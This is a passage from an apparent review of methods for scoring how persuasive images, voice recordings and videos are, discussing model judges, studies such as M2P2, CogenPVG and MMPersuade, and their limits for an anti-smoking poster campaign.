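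Part of that gain may come from the format of the answers. Yes-or-no answers leave all images with the same answer tied, so almost any extra information will help to break the ties. A graded score from the same model might also have broken some of them. Accuracy rose by less than the AUC for every model, with GPT-5 going from 72.0% to 75.9%.

Race also affects the models' judgements. Aghazadeh and Kovashka compared adverts that differed only in the race or gender of the central person. They found that models given the images, including GPT-4o, consistently favoured White people, and that their explanations often mentioned qualities such as elegance. Because the rest of the picture stayed the same, this is firmer evidence of an effect than a correlation across different images. Some audiences may share the preference, so the result doesn't show that the models are wrong about the audience.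 But a department that chose posters by such a score could end up with a campaign showing only White smokers, regardless of the audience it wanted to reach.

Warning the models about misleading cues helped a little. When Park and Kim told them to treat the presence of people as neutral by default, the share of unpersuasive images they judged persuasive fell by an average of 9 points, and recall fell by 4. GPT-5's precision rose from 51.0% to 53.7%. Explaining all nine factors at once had almost no effect. Giving the models a list of the relevant objects in the image made all four slightly worse, perhaps because the list highlighted evidence in favour of the image and included none against it.

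### The coffee machine

Lee and colleagues describe a more specific error, which they call the message-relevance shortcut. For the message "Make coffee at home", a model judged an image persuasive because it showed a well-equipped kitchen with a coffee machine, though people had judged it unpersuasive. The model identified everything in the image correctly, but gave no reason why seeing a coffee machine would make anyone want to use one.

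They measured how often four small open models took the shortcut when prompted to give an explanation before answering. GPT-6 Astra, a much newer OpenAI model, classified each explanation by whether it cited anything beyond the presence of relevant objects. Its classifications matched human ones 90% of the time.

| Model | Shortcut in all "persuasive" verdicts | Shortcut in wrong "persuasive" verdicts |
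|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 65% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 20% | 20% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 14% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2% | 1% |

These figures don't support the shortcut as a general explanation of why models give too many "persuasive" verdicts. It fits Phi, which used the shortcut in most of its "persuasive" verdicts and in an even larger share of the wrong ones. But Qwen used it as often when its verdict was right as when it was wrong, and Gemma hardly used it at all, yet only 53% of Gemma's "persuasive" verdicts were correct. The test may also miss some cases, because it doesn't count an explanation as a shortcut if it includes a claim about the effect on viewers, and a wordy model can add such a claim to any explanation.

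The wording of the question may contribute to the shortcut. Lee and colleagues asked their models, "Does this image persuasively convey the message?" A picture of a kitchen with a coffee machine does convey "Make coffee at home", but the human raters were asked how strongly each image motivated them to act. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because Park and Kim asked their models to predict how persuasive people would find the image, and those models also answered yes too often.

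Whether the shortcut does harm depends on the images. Lee and colleagues ran their main test on AI-generated images, where the untrained Qwen and Phi models had balanced accuracies of 63% and 65%. On images from the web, the same models reached 74% and 76%. Many of the dataset's web images have little to do with their messages, so a model can reject them just by detecting that they show nothing relevant. That would not help the department, because nearly all of its posters will show a cigarette or a smoker. Half of the images in Park and Kim's test came from the web, so GPT-5's 77% may also be higher than it would be on competent posters.

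### Asking for reasons first

Reasoning step by step before answering doesn't seem to help vision-language models judge images, at least when the models are small, though it often helps language models with mathematics. Lee and colleagues found that writing an explanation first lowered balanced accuracy for three of the four models, compared with answering directly. The exception was LLaVA, which answered yes to nearly everything, so its balanced accuracy was already close to chance.

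| Model | Direct answer | Reasons first | Trained on verdicts | Trained on reasons and verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 63.2% | 61.9% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 65.2% | 56.9% | 73.7% | 74.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.7% | 55.2% | 72.1% | 75.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 50.6% | 52.0% | 72.9% | 72.5% |

Park and Kim had mixed results from adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 55% to 68%, Gemma 3's fell from 64% to 51%, and GPT-5's hardly changed. Park and Kim ran GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting for most tests. In the one test where it judged images at a medium setting, with instructions to identify the relevant objects and assess how they fit the message, its accuracy was 65.5%, four points lower than at the lowest setting. This is only modest evidence that more reasoning would not have helped, because the prompt changed along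 with the setting.

Another of their experiments suggests how reasoning could make the models less accurate. The models wrote explanations of how each relevant object affected the image's persuasiveness. GPT-5 then divided each explanation into the part that identified the object, the part that connected it to the message, and the conclusion. Park and Kim deleted parts of the explanations and had the models judge the images again with what was left. Deleting everything except the conclusion improved accuracy for all four models. A model can easily connect an object to the message in almost any relevant picture, and including that connection in the explanation seems to make the model more likely to judge the image persuasive.

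For Lee and colleagues' small models, training worked much better than prompting, with or without explanations. Larger models wrote the explanations after seeing the correct verdict. Some explanations gave only the evidence for the verdict, while others also mentioned evidence against it. They also varied in whether they discussed the whole scene or single details.

Training also largely removed the leniency. Before training, Qwen identified 81% of the persuasive images, and 60% of the images it labeled persuasive actually were. After training with explanations, both figures were about 75%. This is partly because half the training images were persuasive, so the models learned how often to label an image persuasive. They would still pass too many posters from a department whose posters are mostly weak.

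### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A model that explains its verdict seems more useful than one that only gives a score, because the department could use the explanation to improve the poster. The explanation helps only if it is faithful, meaning it reflects what the verdict depended on. A model can give a sensible explanation that had nothing to do with its answer.

Lee and colleagues devised three tests of faithfulness. An explanation is grounded if the image supports what it claims. It is consistent if someone who read only the explanation would arrive at the same verdict. The most demanding test is sensitivity, which involves changing the image. GPT-5 turns the explanation into instructions for weakening the evidence it cites, an image editor carries them out, and the model judges the new version. The explanation passes if

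log P(verdict | original image) − log P(verdict | edited image) > 0,

that is, if the model is now less confident in its original verdict. For example, one model called an image persuasive for the message "Use an exercise ball to balance your body" and cited a colourful anatomical figure sitting on the ball. When the editor replaced the figure with an ordinary person, the model changed its answer to no, so the figure did matter.

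Any fall in confidence counts, even from 80% to 79%. But when Lee and colleagues required a larger one, equivalent to a drop from 80% to about 72%, the pass rates fell by no more than 3.5 points. The averages for the four models were:

| Test | Untrained, reasons first | Trained on reasons and verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 61.5% | 79.3% |
| Consistent | 90.3% | 99.1% |
| Sensitive | 75.1% | 65.7% |

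Training made the explanations more accurate about the image and more consistent with the verdicts, but on average the verdicts depended less on the evidence cited. This sensitivity to the evidence fell in three models and rose in Gemma. Lee and colleagues suggest that training on varied explanations teaches a model to cite minor details as well as important ones.

The baseline for the sensitivity scores is about 50%, because irrelevant edits lowered the models' confidence 49% of the time. An ideal model would probably score below 100%. People who compared the original and edited images thought only 75% of the edits had shifted persuasiveness as intended, and a model shouldn't lose confidence because of an edit that didn't work.

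#### Checking the checker

Having people read thousands of explanations is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also automated the test of groundedness. They first asked GPT-5 whether each explanation fitted its image. GPT-5 agreed poorly with the majority of three human annotators (kappa = 0.145), although the annotators agreed well with one another (0.68). It accepted too many explanations that didn't fit. For example, it accepted a mention of "security personnel" when the image showed people in ordinary clothes with identification badges.

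Lee and colleagues then switched to GPT-6 Astra, rewrote the instructions and added five worked examples. Kappa rose to 0.418, which is moderate agreement. Because they made these changes together, the newer model's contribution is unknown.

The new checker is too strict. On 300 further explanations it agreed with people 86% of the time, but people accepted 33 of the 53 that it rejected. The groundedness scores in the table are therefore inaccurate, but they can be roughly corrected. In the main check, GPT-6 Astra accepted 85.3% of the explanations that people accepted and 25% of those that people rejected. If those rates hold for the small models' explanations, the share that people would accept after training is (0.793 − 0.25) / (0.853 − 0.25), or about 90%. The same calculation gives about 61% before training, so the improvement may be larger than the uncorrected scores suggest.

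Checking consistency was much easier. GPT-5 matched people almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.99), because it only had to read a text and identify which verdict the text supported.

#### Good reasons for wrong verdicts

Even a grounded and consistent explanation is very weak evidence that the verdict is right. Depending on the model, 72% to 83% of the trained models' correct verdicts came with explanations that passed both tests, compared with 74% to 81% of their wrong verdicts. For Phi, wrong verdicts had slightly better explanations than correct ones. Reading the explanations would therefore give a department almost no help in deciding which scores to believe.

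Conversely, one model gave the correct verdict for the message "Prepare for national emergencies" even though it described a first-aid box as a gift box. Lee and colleagues had trained it with rewards for correct verdicts only, so nothing in its training discouraged it from inventing details. In that setting, 27 of its 31 ungrounded explanations accompanied correct verdicts.

The test results also diverged on 246 images that had split the human raters evenly. The trained Qwen and Gemma models scored about as well on groundedness and consistency for these images as for the others. But sensitivity fell from 75% to 52% for Qwen and from 69% to 51% for Gemma, close to the baseline. The models still cited specific evidence, but weakening that evidence made little difference. These results come from a single training run of each model.

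### Newer models

These results all come from models that are now old or small. GPT-5 is the most capable model that either study tested on judging persuasiveness. Lee and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to check explanations, but not to judge the images. Late-2026 models could be less lenient, and evidence from related tasks is mixed.

The most encouraging result comes from advertising. *DiffAuction* (2026), which proposes a way to sell space for products within AI-generated images, uses a model to predict how willing people would be to click on the products shown. Five people rated 570 such images without seeing the model's criteria, and the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 with their average ratings. This is far above the 0.25 that the trained PVP scorer reached, but the task was easier because the model had to predict the average of five ratings rather than one person's rating.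 As with PVP's messages, some of the correlation could also come from the model learning which of the 30 scenes people liked. The ratings measured what people said they would click on, not their actual clicks.

*VisionQ* (2026) is less encouraging. It tested whether vision-language models could compare the outputs of different image-processing methods, a more technical task with less room for taste. The best model agreed with the experts 68.6% of the time, compared with 32.2% for guessing. It was still wrong in one in five of the cases where two independent raters both agreed with the published answer. Telling the models which quality to judge helped little, so a model asked about persuasiveness may still judge general quality. As with Lee and colleagues, training made up for size. A 4-billion-parameter model trained for the task scored 61.0%, while a 26-billion-parameter model from the same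 family without that training scored 56.5%.

More accurate models may not judge images more as people do. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had become better than young adults at telling real faces from artificial ones by July 2026. Yet the models it tested favoured one answer more strongly than any human did, and their confidence poorly predicted whether they were right. They cited the same kinds of clues as people, but the clues matched the model's verdict whether or not it was correct.

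## How can the persuasiveness of speech and video be scored?

The health department could transcribe its voice message and apply a text method, but the score would be the same whether the speaker sounded concerned or bored. A scorer for speech must analyze the voice as well as the words, and one for video must also analyze the moving images. Researchers began working on both problems before AI could generate convincing speech or video, so they trained most existing scorers on recordings of people.

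### Which features of a voice persuade people

Software can easily measure a voice's pitch, loudness, pace and frequency of pauses, but it is harder to establish which of these features persuade listeners. In *How the Voice Persuades*, Van Zant and Berger (2019) ran four experiments in which speakers tried to persuade people by changing how they spoke. The speakers influenced listeners' attitudes and choices, even when listeners noticed the attempt. Van Zant and Berger attribute this to the speakers sounding more confident without seeming less sincere.

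In the recordings, speakers who were trying to persuade spoke louder and at a higher pitch, according to Scientific American. But they changed several features at once, so the analysis doesn't show which ones mattered.

*Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence* reviews an experiment by Chebat and colleagues that varied one vocal feature at a time and kept the others at the speaker's natural level. Listeners liked an advert for a bank card more when the speaker talked faster, louder or with less variation in pitch. Few of them had much reason to care about a bank card, so they probably relied on surface cues (the peripheral route in the elaboration likelihood model). A smoker listening to a message about lung cancer may pay more attention to the argument, and the voice could then matter less or have a different effect.

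The evidence on pitch is contradictory. *Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion* (Vaughan-Johnston et al., 2024) lists lower pitch, faster speech and greater volume among the signals that earlier studies tied to confidence or persuasion. But according to *Prosodic Phrasing of Good Speakers in English and Czech*, most studies find that speakers with higher pitch seem more charismatic, although public-speaking manuals recommend a lower pitch.

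These findings may be compatible, because raising your voice above its usual pitch is different from having a high voice. A scorer that used raw pitch would mostly detect whether the speaker was a man or a woman. Comparing each recording with the same speaker's normal voice would work better, and this is easy with a synthetic voice because the department can generate as many neutral sentences as it needs.

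Synthetic voices can also influence choices. *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (2025) tested female Mandarin voices that sounded authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent or uncertain, in simulated shopping and question-answering. People chose an option more often when one of these voices emphasised it. When used to persuade people during question-answering, the emotional voice worked better than the friendly or urgent one. In the shopping task, exaggerating the voice more did not significantly change how persuasive it was. A score that rises with the amount of emotion would not capture these differences between settings.

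### Combining the voice with the words

The best-known early data for training a scorer is the Persuasive Opinion Multimedia dataset, released in 2014. It contains 1,000 film reviews from the website ExpoTV, each showing one person talking to a camera for about 90 seconds. Half of the reviewers loved the film and half disliked it.

Chatterjee, Park and colleagues, in *Verbal Behaviors and Persuasiveness in Online Multimedia Content*, describe how three people rated each speaker from 1 (very unpersuasive) to 7 (very persuasive). These are ratings of perceived persuasiveness. The researchers also measured four signs of hesitation. For a 30-second voice message with 75 words, three "ums", one stutter and six seconds of silence, these would be:

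- Filled pauses: 3/75 = 0.04 per word
- Stutters: 1/75 = 0.013 per word
- Articulation rate: 75 words in 24 seconds of actual speech, or 3.1 per second
- Silence: 6/30 = 20% of the recording

A simple classifier then used these numbers, the words and word pairs in the transcript, or both, to predict whether a speaker was persuasive. No speaker or film appeared in both the training and test data.

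| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the more common answer | 51.1% |
| Hesitation and pace | 63.0% |
| Words | 76.7% |
| Words, hesitation and pace | 78.6% |

Hesitation and pace predicted the ratings to some extent, but adding them to the words improved accuracy by two points, which was not statistically significant. The voice may matter more than this result suggests, because the four measures leave out pitch, loudness and emotion. The dataset's creators reported elsewhere that combining sound, words and appearance predicted the ratings better than any one of them alone.

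The test was also easier than real use, because Chatterjee and colleagues kept only the 300 videos with the most extreme average ratings. *Preserving Intermediate Objectives* (2017) set a more realistic task by adding a neutral category for videos with an average rating between 3 and 5.

The raters probably agreed less than the published figure suggests. Individual ratings correlated at 0.7 with the average for the same video, but that average includes the rating itself. Even if three people answered at random, each person's ratings would correlate with the average at about √(1/3), or 0.58. If all three raters are equally reliable, the correlation between any two of them is only (3 × 0.7² − 1)/2, or about 0.24.

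Some of what the classifier learned applies only to film reviews. The phrase "it says" counted against a speaker, because unpersuasive reviewers tended to read facts from the DVD case. In an anti-smoking message, "it says" might introduce the warning on a cigarette packet.

The hesitation measures would also help little in comparing AI voices. A speech generator that reads a script fluently produces no stutters or filled pauses unless asked to, so all of the department's voice messages would score nearly the same.

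### Audio models as judges

Audio-language models, which accept recordings as well as text, could replace these hand-picked measurements. The department could play a message to one and ask how persuasive the message sounds. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published an audio model designed to judge persuasiveness, or a test of how well a general one does it.

The closest work is on other qualities of speech, which a voice can have without being convincing. *SpeechCritic* (2026), which trains a judge on a limited number of human preferences, notes that much of the earlier research is about naturalness or acoustic quality.

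*AudioJudge* (2025) comes closer, because it has a model compare two spoken answers on both content and delivery. Under its instructions, a flat voice saying "I am speaking excitedly" should lose to one that sounds excited. *StanceBench* (2026) has models judge a speaker's attitude or tone and list the cues behind their answers. Either design would be easy to adapt to persuasion, but researchers would then have to check the models' answers against listeners' reactions.

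An audio model may judge persuasiveness from different vocal cues than listeners do. Li, Nayak and Coler (2026), in *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?*, used a speech generator to vary pace, pitch variation and loudness independently. Loudness most influenced whether people heard sarcasm, while the audio model gave more weight to pace. If the same happens with persuasion, a model could agree with listeners on ordinary recordings, where loudness and pace often change together, but fail on synthetic voices that change only one.

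Audio judges can also rely on accompanying text instead of the recording. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) gave judges recordings with incorrect written labels. The four judges that could identify languages from audio almost always ignored labels naming the wrong language, but incorrect emotion labels tended to override the recording. If a department told a judge "this is our warm, caring version", the judge's assessment might just repeat that description.

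*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) investigates whether speech judges give too much weight to acoustic cues such as loudness, length and liveliness. For persuasion, it is hard to say how much is too much. Loudness shouldn't raise a recording's naturalness score, but a persuasiveness scorer should reward it if it makes the speaker more convincing. Only experiments on listeners can show how much weight each cue should get.

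#### Judges that never hear the speech

Several systems assess speeches with a text model. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), the prompt describes the model as a member of a debate audience, but the model receives only a transcript. TRACE, described in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, converts acoustic measurements into a written description for the text model to assess.

*Enhancing Public Speaking Skills in Engineering Students Through AI* (2025) does something similar with voice and gesture. If a student says "I was shocked!" in a high voice with open palms, the text file records the words, the pitch and the gesture. However, the paper's criterion for a persuasive message gives full marks for a clear argument, powerful evidence and no fallacies. It doesn't cover delivery, so a student who mumbled throughout could still get full marks for persuasion.

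Researchers still use human listeners to measure how persuasive spoken AI debates are. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) had three people score each debate and vote before and after it. When both sides were reasonably good, the listeners' existing beliefs seemed to matter more than the debaters' strategies. An automated judge given only the speaker's audio has no information about those beliefs.

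### How software takes a video apart

People seem more persuasive on video than in audio or text, according to a 2013 study of YouTube speakers cited in *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016). To capture what video adds, scoring software usually analyses the pictures, words and sound separately, then combines the results. *M2P2* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach to predict how many votes a speaker in a televised debate will win.

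| Step | What M2P2 keeps | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Sample the pictures | Two frames per second | Fast movement and brief images |
| Find the speaker | The face | Gestures, setting and on-screen graphics |
| Get the words | A transcript | Tone, and any words the software misreads |
| Measure the sound | Half-second averages of vocal features | Very short pauses and changes |
| Combine everything | One prediction | Which moment produced the effect |

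M2P2 would use 60 of the 750 frames in a 30-second anti-smoking video at 25 frames per second, so it could miss a photograph of a diseased lung that appeared for a third of a second. Even if it sampled the right frame, it would discard the lung because it keeps only faces. This simplification is sensible for debates, where the speakers move around a lot, but it makes M2P2 unsuitable for most adverts.

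The separate inputs also contain errors. In one example, the camera cut to a man while a woman was speaking, and the software treated his face as hers. In another, it read the text of a milk advert as part of the subtitles. Combining inputs can limit the effect of such errors, since the words may still be correct when the software has picked the wrong face.

Software can combine inputs through early fusion, which joins all the measurements into one list before making a prediction, or late fusion, which makes a separate prediction from each input and then combines the predictions. Brilman (2015), in *A multimodal predictive model of successful debaters*, studied expert debaters. A related system used late fusion, taking a majority vote among classifiers for the face, voice and words.

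Majority voting fails when the meaning depends on how the words, voice and picture combine. Suppose a video shows a man coughing into an oxygen mask while a voice says bitterly, "Go on, have another one." On their own, the words encourage smoking and the voice sounds hostile. A viewer understands the irony because the picture and the words appear together. A model using early fusion could in principle learn to recognise this irony, but it would need many similar examples.

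### M2P2: predicting votes from face, voice and words

The main strength of M2P2 is the outcome it predicts. On the Chinese debate show Qipashuo, 100 audience members vote for or against a motion and can change their votes as the speakers take turns. A speaker's persuasiveness is

(votes after the speech − votes before it) / size of the audience.

If support rises from 40 to 52 out of 100, the speaker scores 0.12. This score measures a change in stated opinion, so it is closer to attitude change than the film-review ratings are. But there is no control group, and the audience has also heard the earlier speeches. It may reward speakers for being funny, too.

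#### How the prediction works

M2P2 starts with 73 measurements of the voice for each half-second, the output of an emotion-recognition network for each face, and a list of numbers representing each word. A neural network condenses each of the three sequences to 16 numbers by keeping the highest value that each number reaches during the clip, so a peak that occurs once can count as much as one that occurs ten times.

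The system then combines the three inputs in two ways. One part looks for what they have in common, for example when a happy face accompanies happy words. The other keeps them separate and gives more weight to inputs that predict well by themselves:

weight of an input = exp(−50 × its error) / the sum of the same term for all three inputs

If the errors were 0.016 for words, 0.017 for voice and 0.019 for face, the weights would be 0.36, 0.34 and 0.31. Finally, M2P2 adds two more inputs, the number of votes before the speech and the speech's length, and makes its prediction.

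The median weights in the trained system were 0.42 for words, 0.33 for the face and 0.24 for the voice. But when Bai and colleagues tested each input separately, the voice predicted votes slightly better than the face, so the face's higher weight doesn't show that faces persuaded the audience more than voices did. The weights come from different data than the final test, and the voice also contributes through the part of the system that looks for common information.

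#### How accurate it was

| Input | Mean squared error | Typical error, in votes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.019 | 14 |
| Voice | 0.017 | 13 |
| Words | 0.016 | 13 |
| All three | 0.011 | 10 |

The typical errors are the square roots of the mean squared errors. Combining the inputs clearly helped, and M2P2's error was 27% lower than the best earlier method's. But every version was also given the number of votes the speaker's side had before the speech. That number may predict a lot without any video, since a side with 95 votes can gain only five more.

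The dataset has only 205 speeches, from 21 episodes. To get more training examples, Bai and colleagues cut the speeches into 2,297 pieces and labeled each piece with the result of the whole speech. The model was therefore trained to rate the weakest part of a speech as highly as the strongest.

M2P2 also predicted whether a speaker's team won a debate, using one-minute clips from the American series Intelligence Squared. It was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% for the best earlier method and about 50% for guessing. One minute may contain little evidence of who will win a long debate, so a much higher score might not be possible. But with 852 clips, the gain over the earlier method is only about 14 more correct predictions.

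### Is there still no way to do without viewers?

*AI-Empowered Persuasive Video Generation* (Liu and Yu, 2021) reviewed systems that assemble promotional videos for online shops and stated that there was "no methodology for evaluating the persuasiveness of videos without involving human viewers". Taken literally, this was too strong, because M2P2 could already score a new debate speech without human viewers. But M2P2 had been trained only on debates, so there was no reason to trust its scores for adverts.

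*Exploiting Multimodal Affect and Semantics* describes another earlier system, which predicts whether a web video is politically persuasive. It worked best when it used viewers' comments as well as the sound and pictures, so its best results depended on people having already watched the video.

Liu and Yu thought the solution was a dataset of ratings for many types of video, with information about the raters. *PVP* has since provided a similar dataset for images. Nothing comparable seems to exist for AI-generated video, so general-purpose models serve as judges instead. Software can now give any video a persuasiveness score, but there is little evidence that these scores are accurate.

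### How *CogenPVG* evaluated its videos

*CogenPVG*, from September 2026, has the most detailed comparison so far of human and model judgments of AI-generated persuasive video. The system takes a topic and a position, such as support for buying a used car, and makes a short video with narration, music and captions. Each video costs about $2.21 and takes 34 minutes to make, so when testing many versions, recruiting viewers would soon cost more than making the videos.

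The system's critic agents score each piece of a video and suggest changes. The main critic, GPT-4o, could not process sound through the service the researchers used, so they added a second model, Qwen3-Omni, to assess the narration and music. Because different models checked the pictures and the sound, both models could miss a mismatch between the two. Qwen3-Omni was also given a target emotion and asked to judge whether the voice conveyed it, and this kind of label can mislead audio judges.

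For the final evaluation, the researchers chose 36 topics from *PVP*. *CogenPVG* and five other systems each generated 72 videos, one supporting and one opposing each topic, for a total of 432. People and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the videos in three ways.

#### Head-to-head comparisons

In the first test, 36 people compared *CogenPVG*'s videos with those of rival systems. They judged each of 360 pairs twice, giving 720 judgements, or 144 per rival. Gemini was told to act as an ordinary viewer and compared the same pairs in both orders. Some judgements were ties.

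| Rival system | People: *CogenPVG* won / lost | Gemini: *CogenPVG* won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| MM-StoryAgent (narrated stories) | 64% / 22% | 65% / 31% |
| Anim-Director (animated stories) | 79% / 9% | 90% / 4% |
| VideoGen (stock footage) | 69% / 19% | 92% / 4% |
| DirectPVG (simplified *CogenPVG*) | 54% / 20% | 66% / 34% |
| AutoPVG (single-agent *CogenPVG*) | 49% / 22% | 61% / 38% |

Both people and Gemini preferred *CogenPVG* to every rival. The result against AutoPVG, the closest rival, is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the two judgements of each pair are counted as one, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between its wins and losses runs from about 9 to 46 percentage points.

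Gemini's margins were less reliable. Its ratings of VideoGen were much harsher than people's, perhaps because the stock footage often didn't match the narration. People rated more than a quarter of the comparisons with the two simplified versions as ties, while Gemini rated almost none as ties. A department that used Gemini to choose between two similar videos would usually get a winner even when viewers saw no difference.

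People also disagreed with one another about which video was better. Agreement between the two rounds of judgements was only 0.325 on Cohen's kappa.

#### Attitude shift

In the second test, people rated their agreement with the video's position from 1 to 5, and the score was the increase in their rating. The test produced 864 measurements, 144 for each system. *CogenPVG*'s videos raised agreement by an average of 0.60 points, compared with 0.44 for AutoPVG, 0.35 for DirectPVG and between 0.13 and 0.26 for the other systems.

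These figures are better evidence of persuasion than the head-to-head preferences, but there was again no control group. The lack of one affects all the systems, so the differences between them are more informative than the figures themselves. The difference from AutoPVG is uncertain, though. If individual shifts had a standard deviation of 1 point, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.39.

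Gemini simulated viewers with each possible starting opinion, and their shifts were much larger. After a *CogenPVG* video, viewers who began at 1 moved up by an average of 3.27 points, from strong disagreement to agreement. Those who began at 3 moved up by 1.59, and those who began at 4 moved up by 1.00, so practically all of the last group ended at the maximum.

Gemini's shifts, averaged over the five starting points, ranked the six systems in a similar order to people's shifts (a rank correlation of 0.77). Six systems are too few for this to show much, and three of them are versions of *CogenPVG*. Like the comparison of text methods, this doesn't test how well Gemini ranks individual items.

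#### Subjective ratings

In the third test, the researchers used 36 of the goals and removed some of the critics to see which critics mattered. People and Gemini rated the videos from 1 to 5 on persuasiveness and six other qualities, including credibility and emotional pull.

| Version | Persuasive: people / Gemini | Emotional: people / Gemini | Memorable: people / Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All critics | 3.76 / 4.80 | 3.56 / 4.38 | 3.43 / 4.00 |
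| No argument critic | 3.42 / 4.75 | 3.26 / 4.50 | 3.04 / 4.06 |
| No presentation critics | 3.17 / 4.68 | 2.98 / 4.44 | 2.85 / 4.03 |
| No critics | 3.57 / 4.67 | 3.02 / 4.36 | 2.98 / 4.03 |

Gemini gave nearly everything a high score for persuasiveness. Its four averages lie within 0.13 points of each other, while people's averages span 0.60 points. Both Gemini and people rated the full version most persuasive, but people ranked the version without critics second and Gemini ranked it last. Gemini gave its lowest memorability score to the version that people rated most memorable.

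People also found videos made with only one kind of critic less persuasive than videos made with none. The researchers suggest that good arguments and good presentation have to work together, so improving just one can make a video less persuasive. With only 36 goals, the pattern could be partly due to chance. If it is real, a scorer that adds separate marks for argument and presentation will sometimes give the less persuasive video a higher score.

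The participants were all native Chinese speakers watching videos in Chinese, so the results may not apply to other audiences. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an old model by September 2026, and a newer one might use more of the scale. *CogenPVG* calls the model judgements exploratory and treats the human ones as the gold standard.

### Clicks, likes and memory

Companies that show adverts online have far more data on what viewers do than on what they believe. According to Liu and Yu, the most accurate way to compare two sets of promotional videos is to split a shop's visitors between them and count orders or items added to the basket. This test measures behaviour directly but needs real customers. A scorer trained on past tests could predict the result for a new video.

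The choice of action matters, though. Suppose the department runs two videos with a link to its quitline:

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Average time watched | 24 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Clicks on the link | 500 | 200 |
| Calls to the quitline | 20 | 30 |

With these invented figures, a scorer trained on viewing time or clicks would rank Video A higher, although Video B produced more calls. A mystery that resolves only in the last few seconds keeps people watching, and a vague promise makes them click to find out more, whether or not they want to quit.

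Past viewing data can also mislead the scorer if nobody assigned the videos at random. A platform that shows anti-smoking videos mainly to people who already search for ways to quit will record plenty of clicks for them. The scorer may then give high scores to whatever the platform showed to that audience.

Likes are even harder to interpret. PersuasionBench treats them as a sign of persuasiveness, but Liu and Yu list two image datasets that use them to measure beauty, and likes can't cleanly measure both.

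Memorability is more plausibly part of persuasion, because a viewer who forgets an advert is less likely to act on it later. To measure it, researchers show people a sequence of images or clips and ask them to press a button whenever they recognise one from earlier. Each item's score reflects how many people recognise it. Liu and Yu describe two datasets that each contain 10,000 short videos, averaging three seconds in Memento10k and seven in VideoMem. For VideoMem, researchers tested people after a few minutes and again after one to three days, so a scorer trained on it can estimate whether people will still remember a video days later.

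The *CogenPVG* ratings of memorability are a weaker measure because they record how well viewers think they will remember a video. Even a real memory test checks only whether people recognise the clip. A smoker might recognise a clip of a burning cigarette two days later but remember neither the warning nor the quitline number.

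## Can a model stand in for the human audience?

The health department could also test its posters on a simulated persuadee, an AI model that plays a smoker. Most text methods already work this way. *MMPersuade* (Qiu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to models that accept visual input.

### How the conversations work

Qiu and colleagues started with 450 written dialogues in three equal groups. In the commercial dialogues, one character tries to persuade another to buy or choose something. In the subjective and behavioural dialogues, the persuader tries to change an opinion or a habit, such as a political view or a diet. In the adversarial dialogues, the persuader argues for a falsehood.

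GPT-4o designed a meme, infographic, photograph, poster or video to make the same case as each persuasive message. Image and video generators then produced 62,160 images and 4,756 eight-second videos with sound. Three people checked 125 examples and found them fairly realistic and very close to their instructions, but nobody checked whether the images and videos persuaded people.

In one commercial scenario, Tom usually buys coffee at Starbucks, and his friend Jerry wants him to try a local café called The Bean Palace. The model reads a description of Tom and plays him for six turns. Jerry's messages come from a prepared set and don't depend on Tom's replies. This keeps the comparison fair, although a persuader who adapted to the replies might do better. The adversarial conversations last ten turns and go ahead only if the model starts with the correct answer.

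Each scenario has three versions: text alone, text with a written caption of the picture, and text with the picture itself. The researchers slightly reworded the text in the third version to refer to the picture, so part of any advantage for pictures could come from the new wording. The paper describes the tested picture condition as text plus an image and gives no separate results for video, so we can't yet learn from the thousands of videos how well video persuades.

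### Two ways to read the model's stance

The first way is to have GPT-4o rate Tom's agreement in each reply from 1 (completely opposed) to 5 (completely supportive), with 4 or 5 counting as convinced. On 104 replies, these ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the majority view of three annotators. GPT-4o can therefore detect whether the simulated Tom agrees, but this doesn't show that a real person like Tom would agree.

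The second way uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible answers. The researchers compare the probability of "The Bean Palace" with that of "Starbucks", and count Tom as convinced once The Bean Palace is more probable. They call this the model's implicit belief. It is closer to a choice than to an opinion, though it doesn't involve a real purchase.

The two readings can differ considerably. In one version of the commercial test, the model acted as Tom's shopping assistant and was told that he strongly preferred his usual option. GPT-4o classified 1,956 conversations as convinced, but in 626 of them, about a third, the probabilities never favoured the new option, so the model would still have bought the usual coffee despite agreeing in words.

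### A score that rewards early persuasion

Qiu and colleagues combine the timing and strength of persuasion in one number, which they call persuasion discounted cumulative gain (PDCG):

PDCG = discount(T) × strength

T is the first turn at which the persuadee is convinced. Strength is either the agreement rating divided by 5 or the probability of the persuader's option. The discount is 1/T in the linear version and 1/log₂(T + 1) in the logarithmic version, which penalises delay less. The score is 0 if the persuadee is never convinced.

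Suppose the department tries three posters on a simulated smoker:

| Poster | First convinced | Agreement | Linear score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Turn 1 | 4 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.80 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.80 |
| B | Turn 3 | 5 | 1/3 × 1 = 0.33 | 1/2 × 1 = 0.50 |
| C | Never | – | 0 | 0 |

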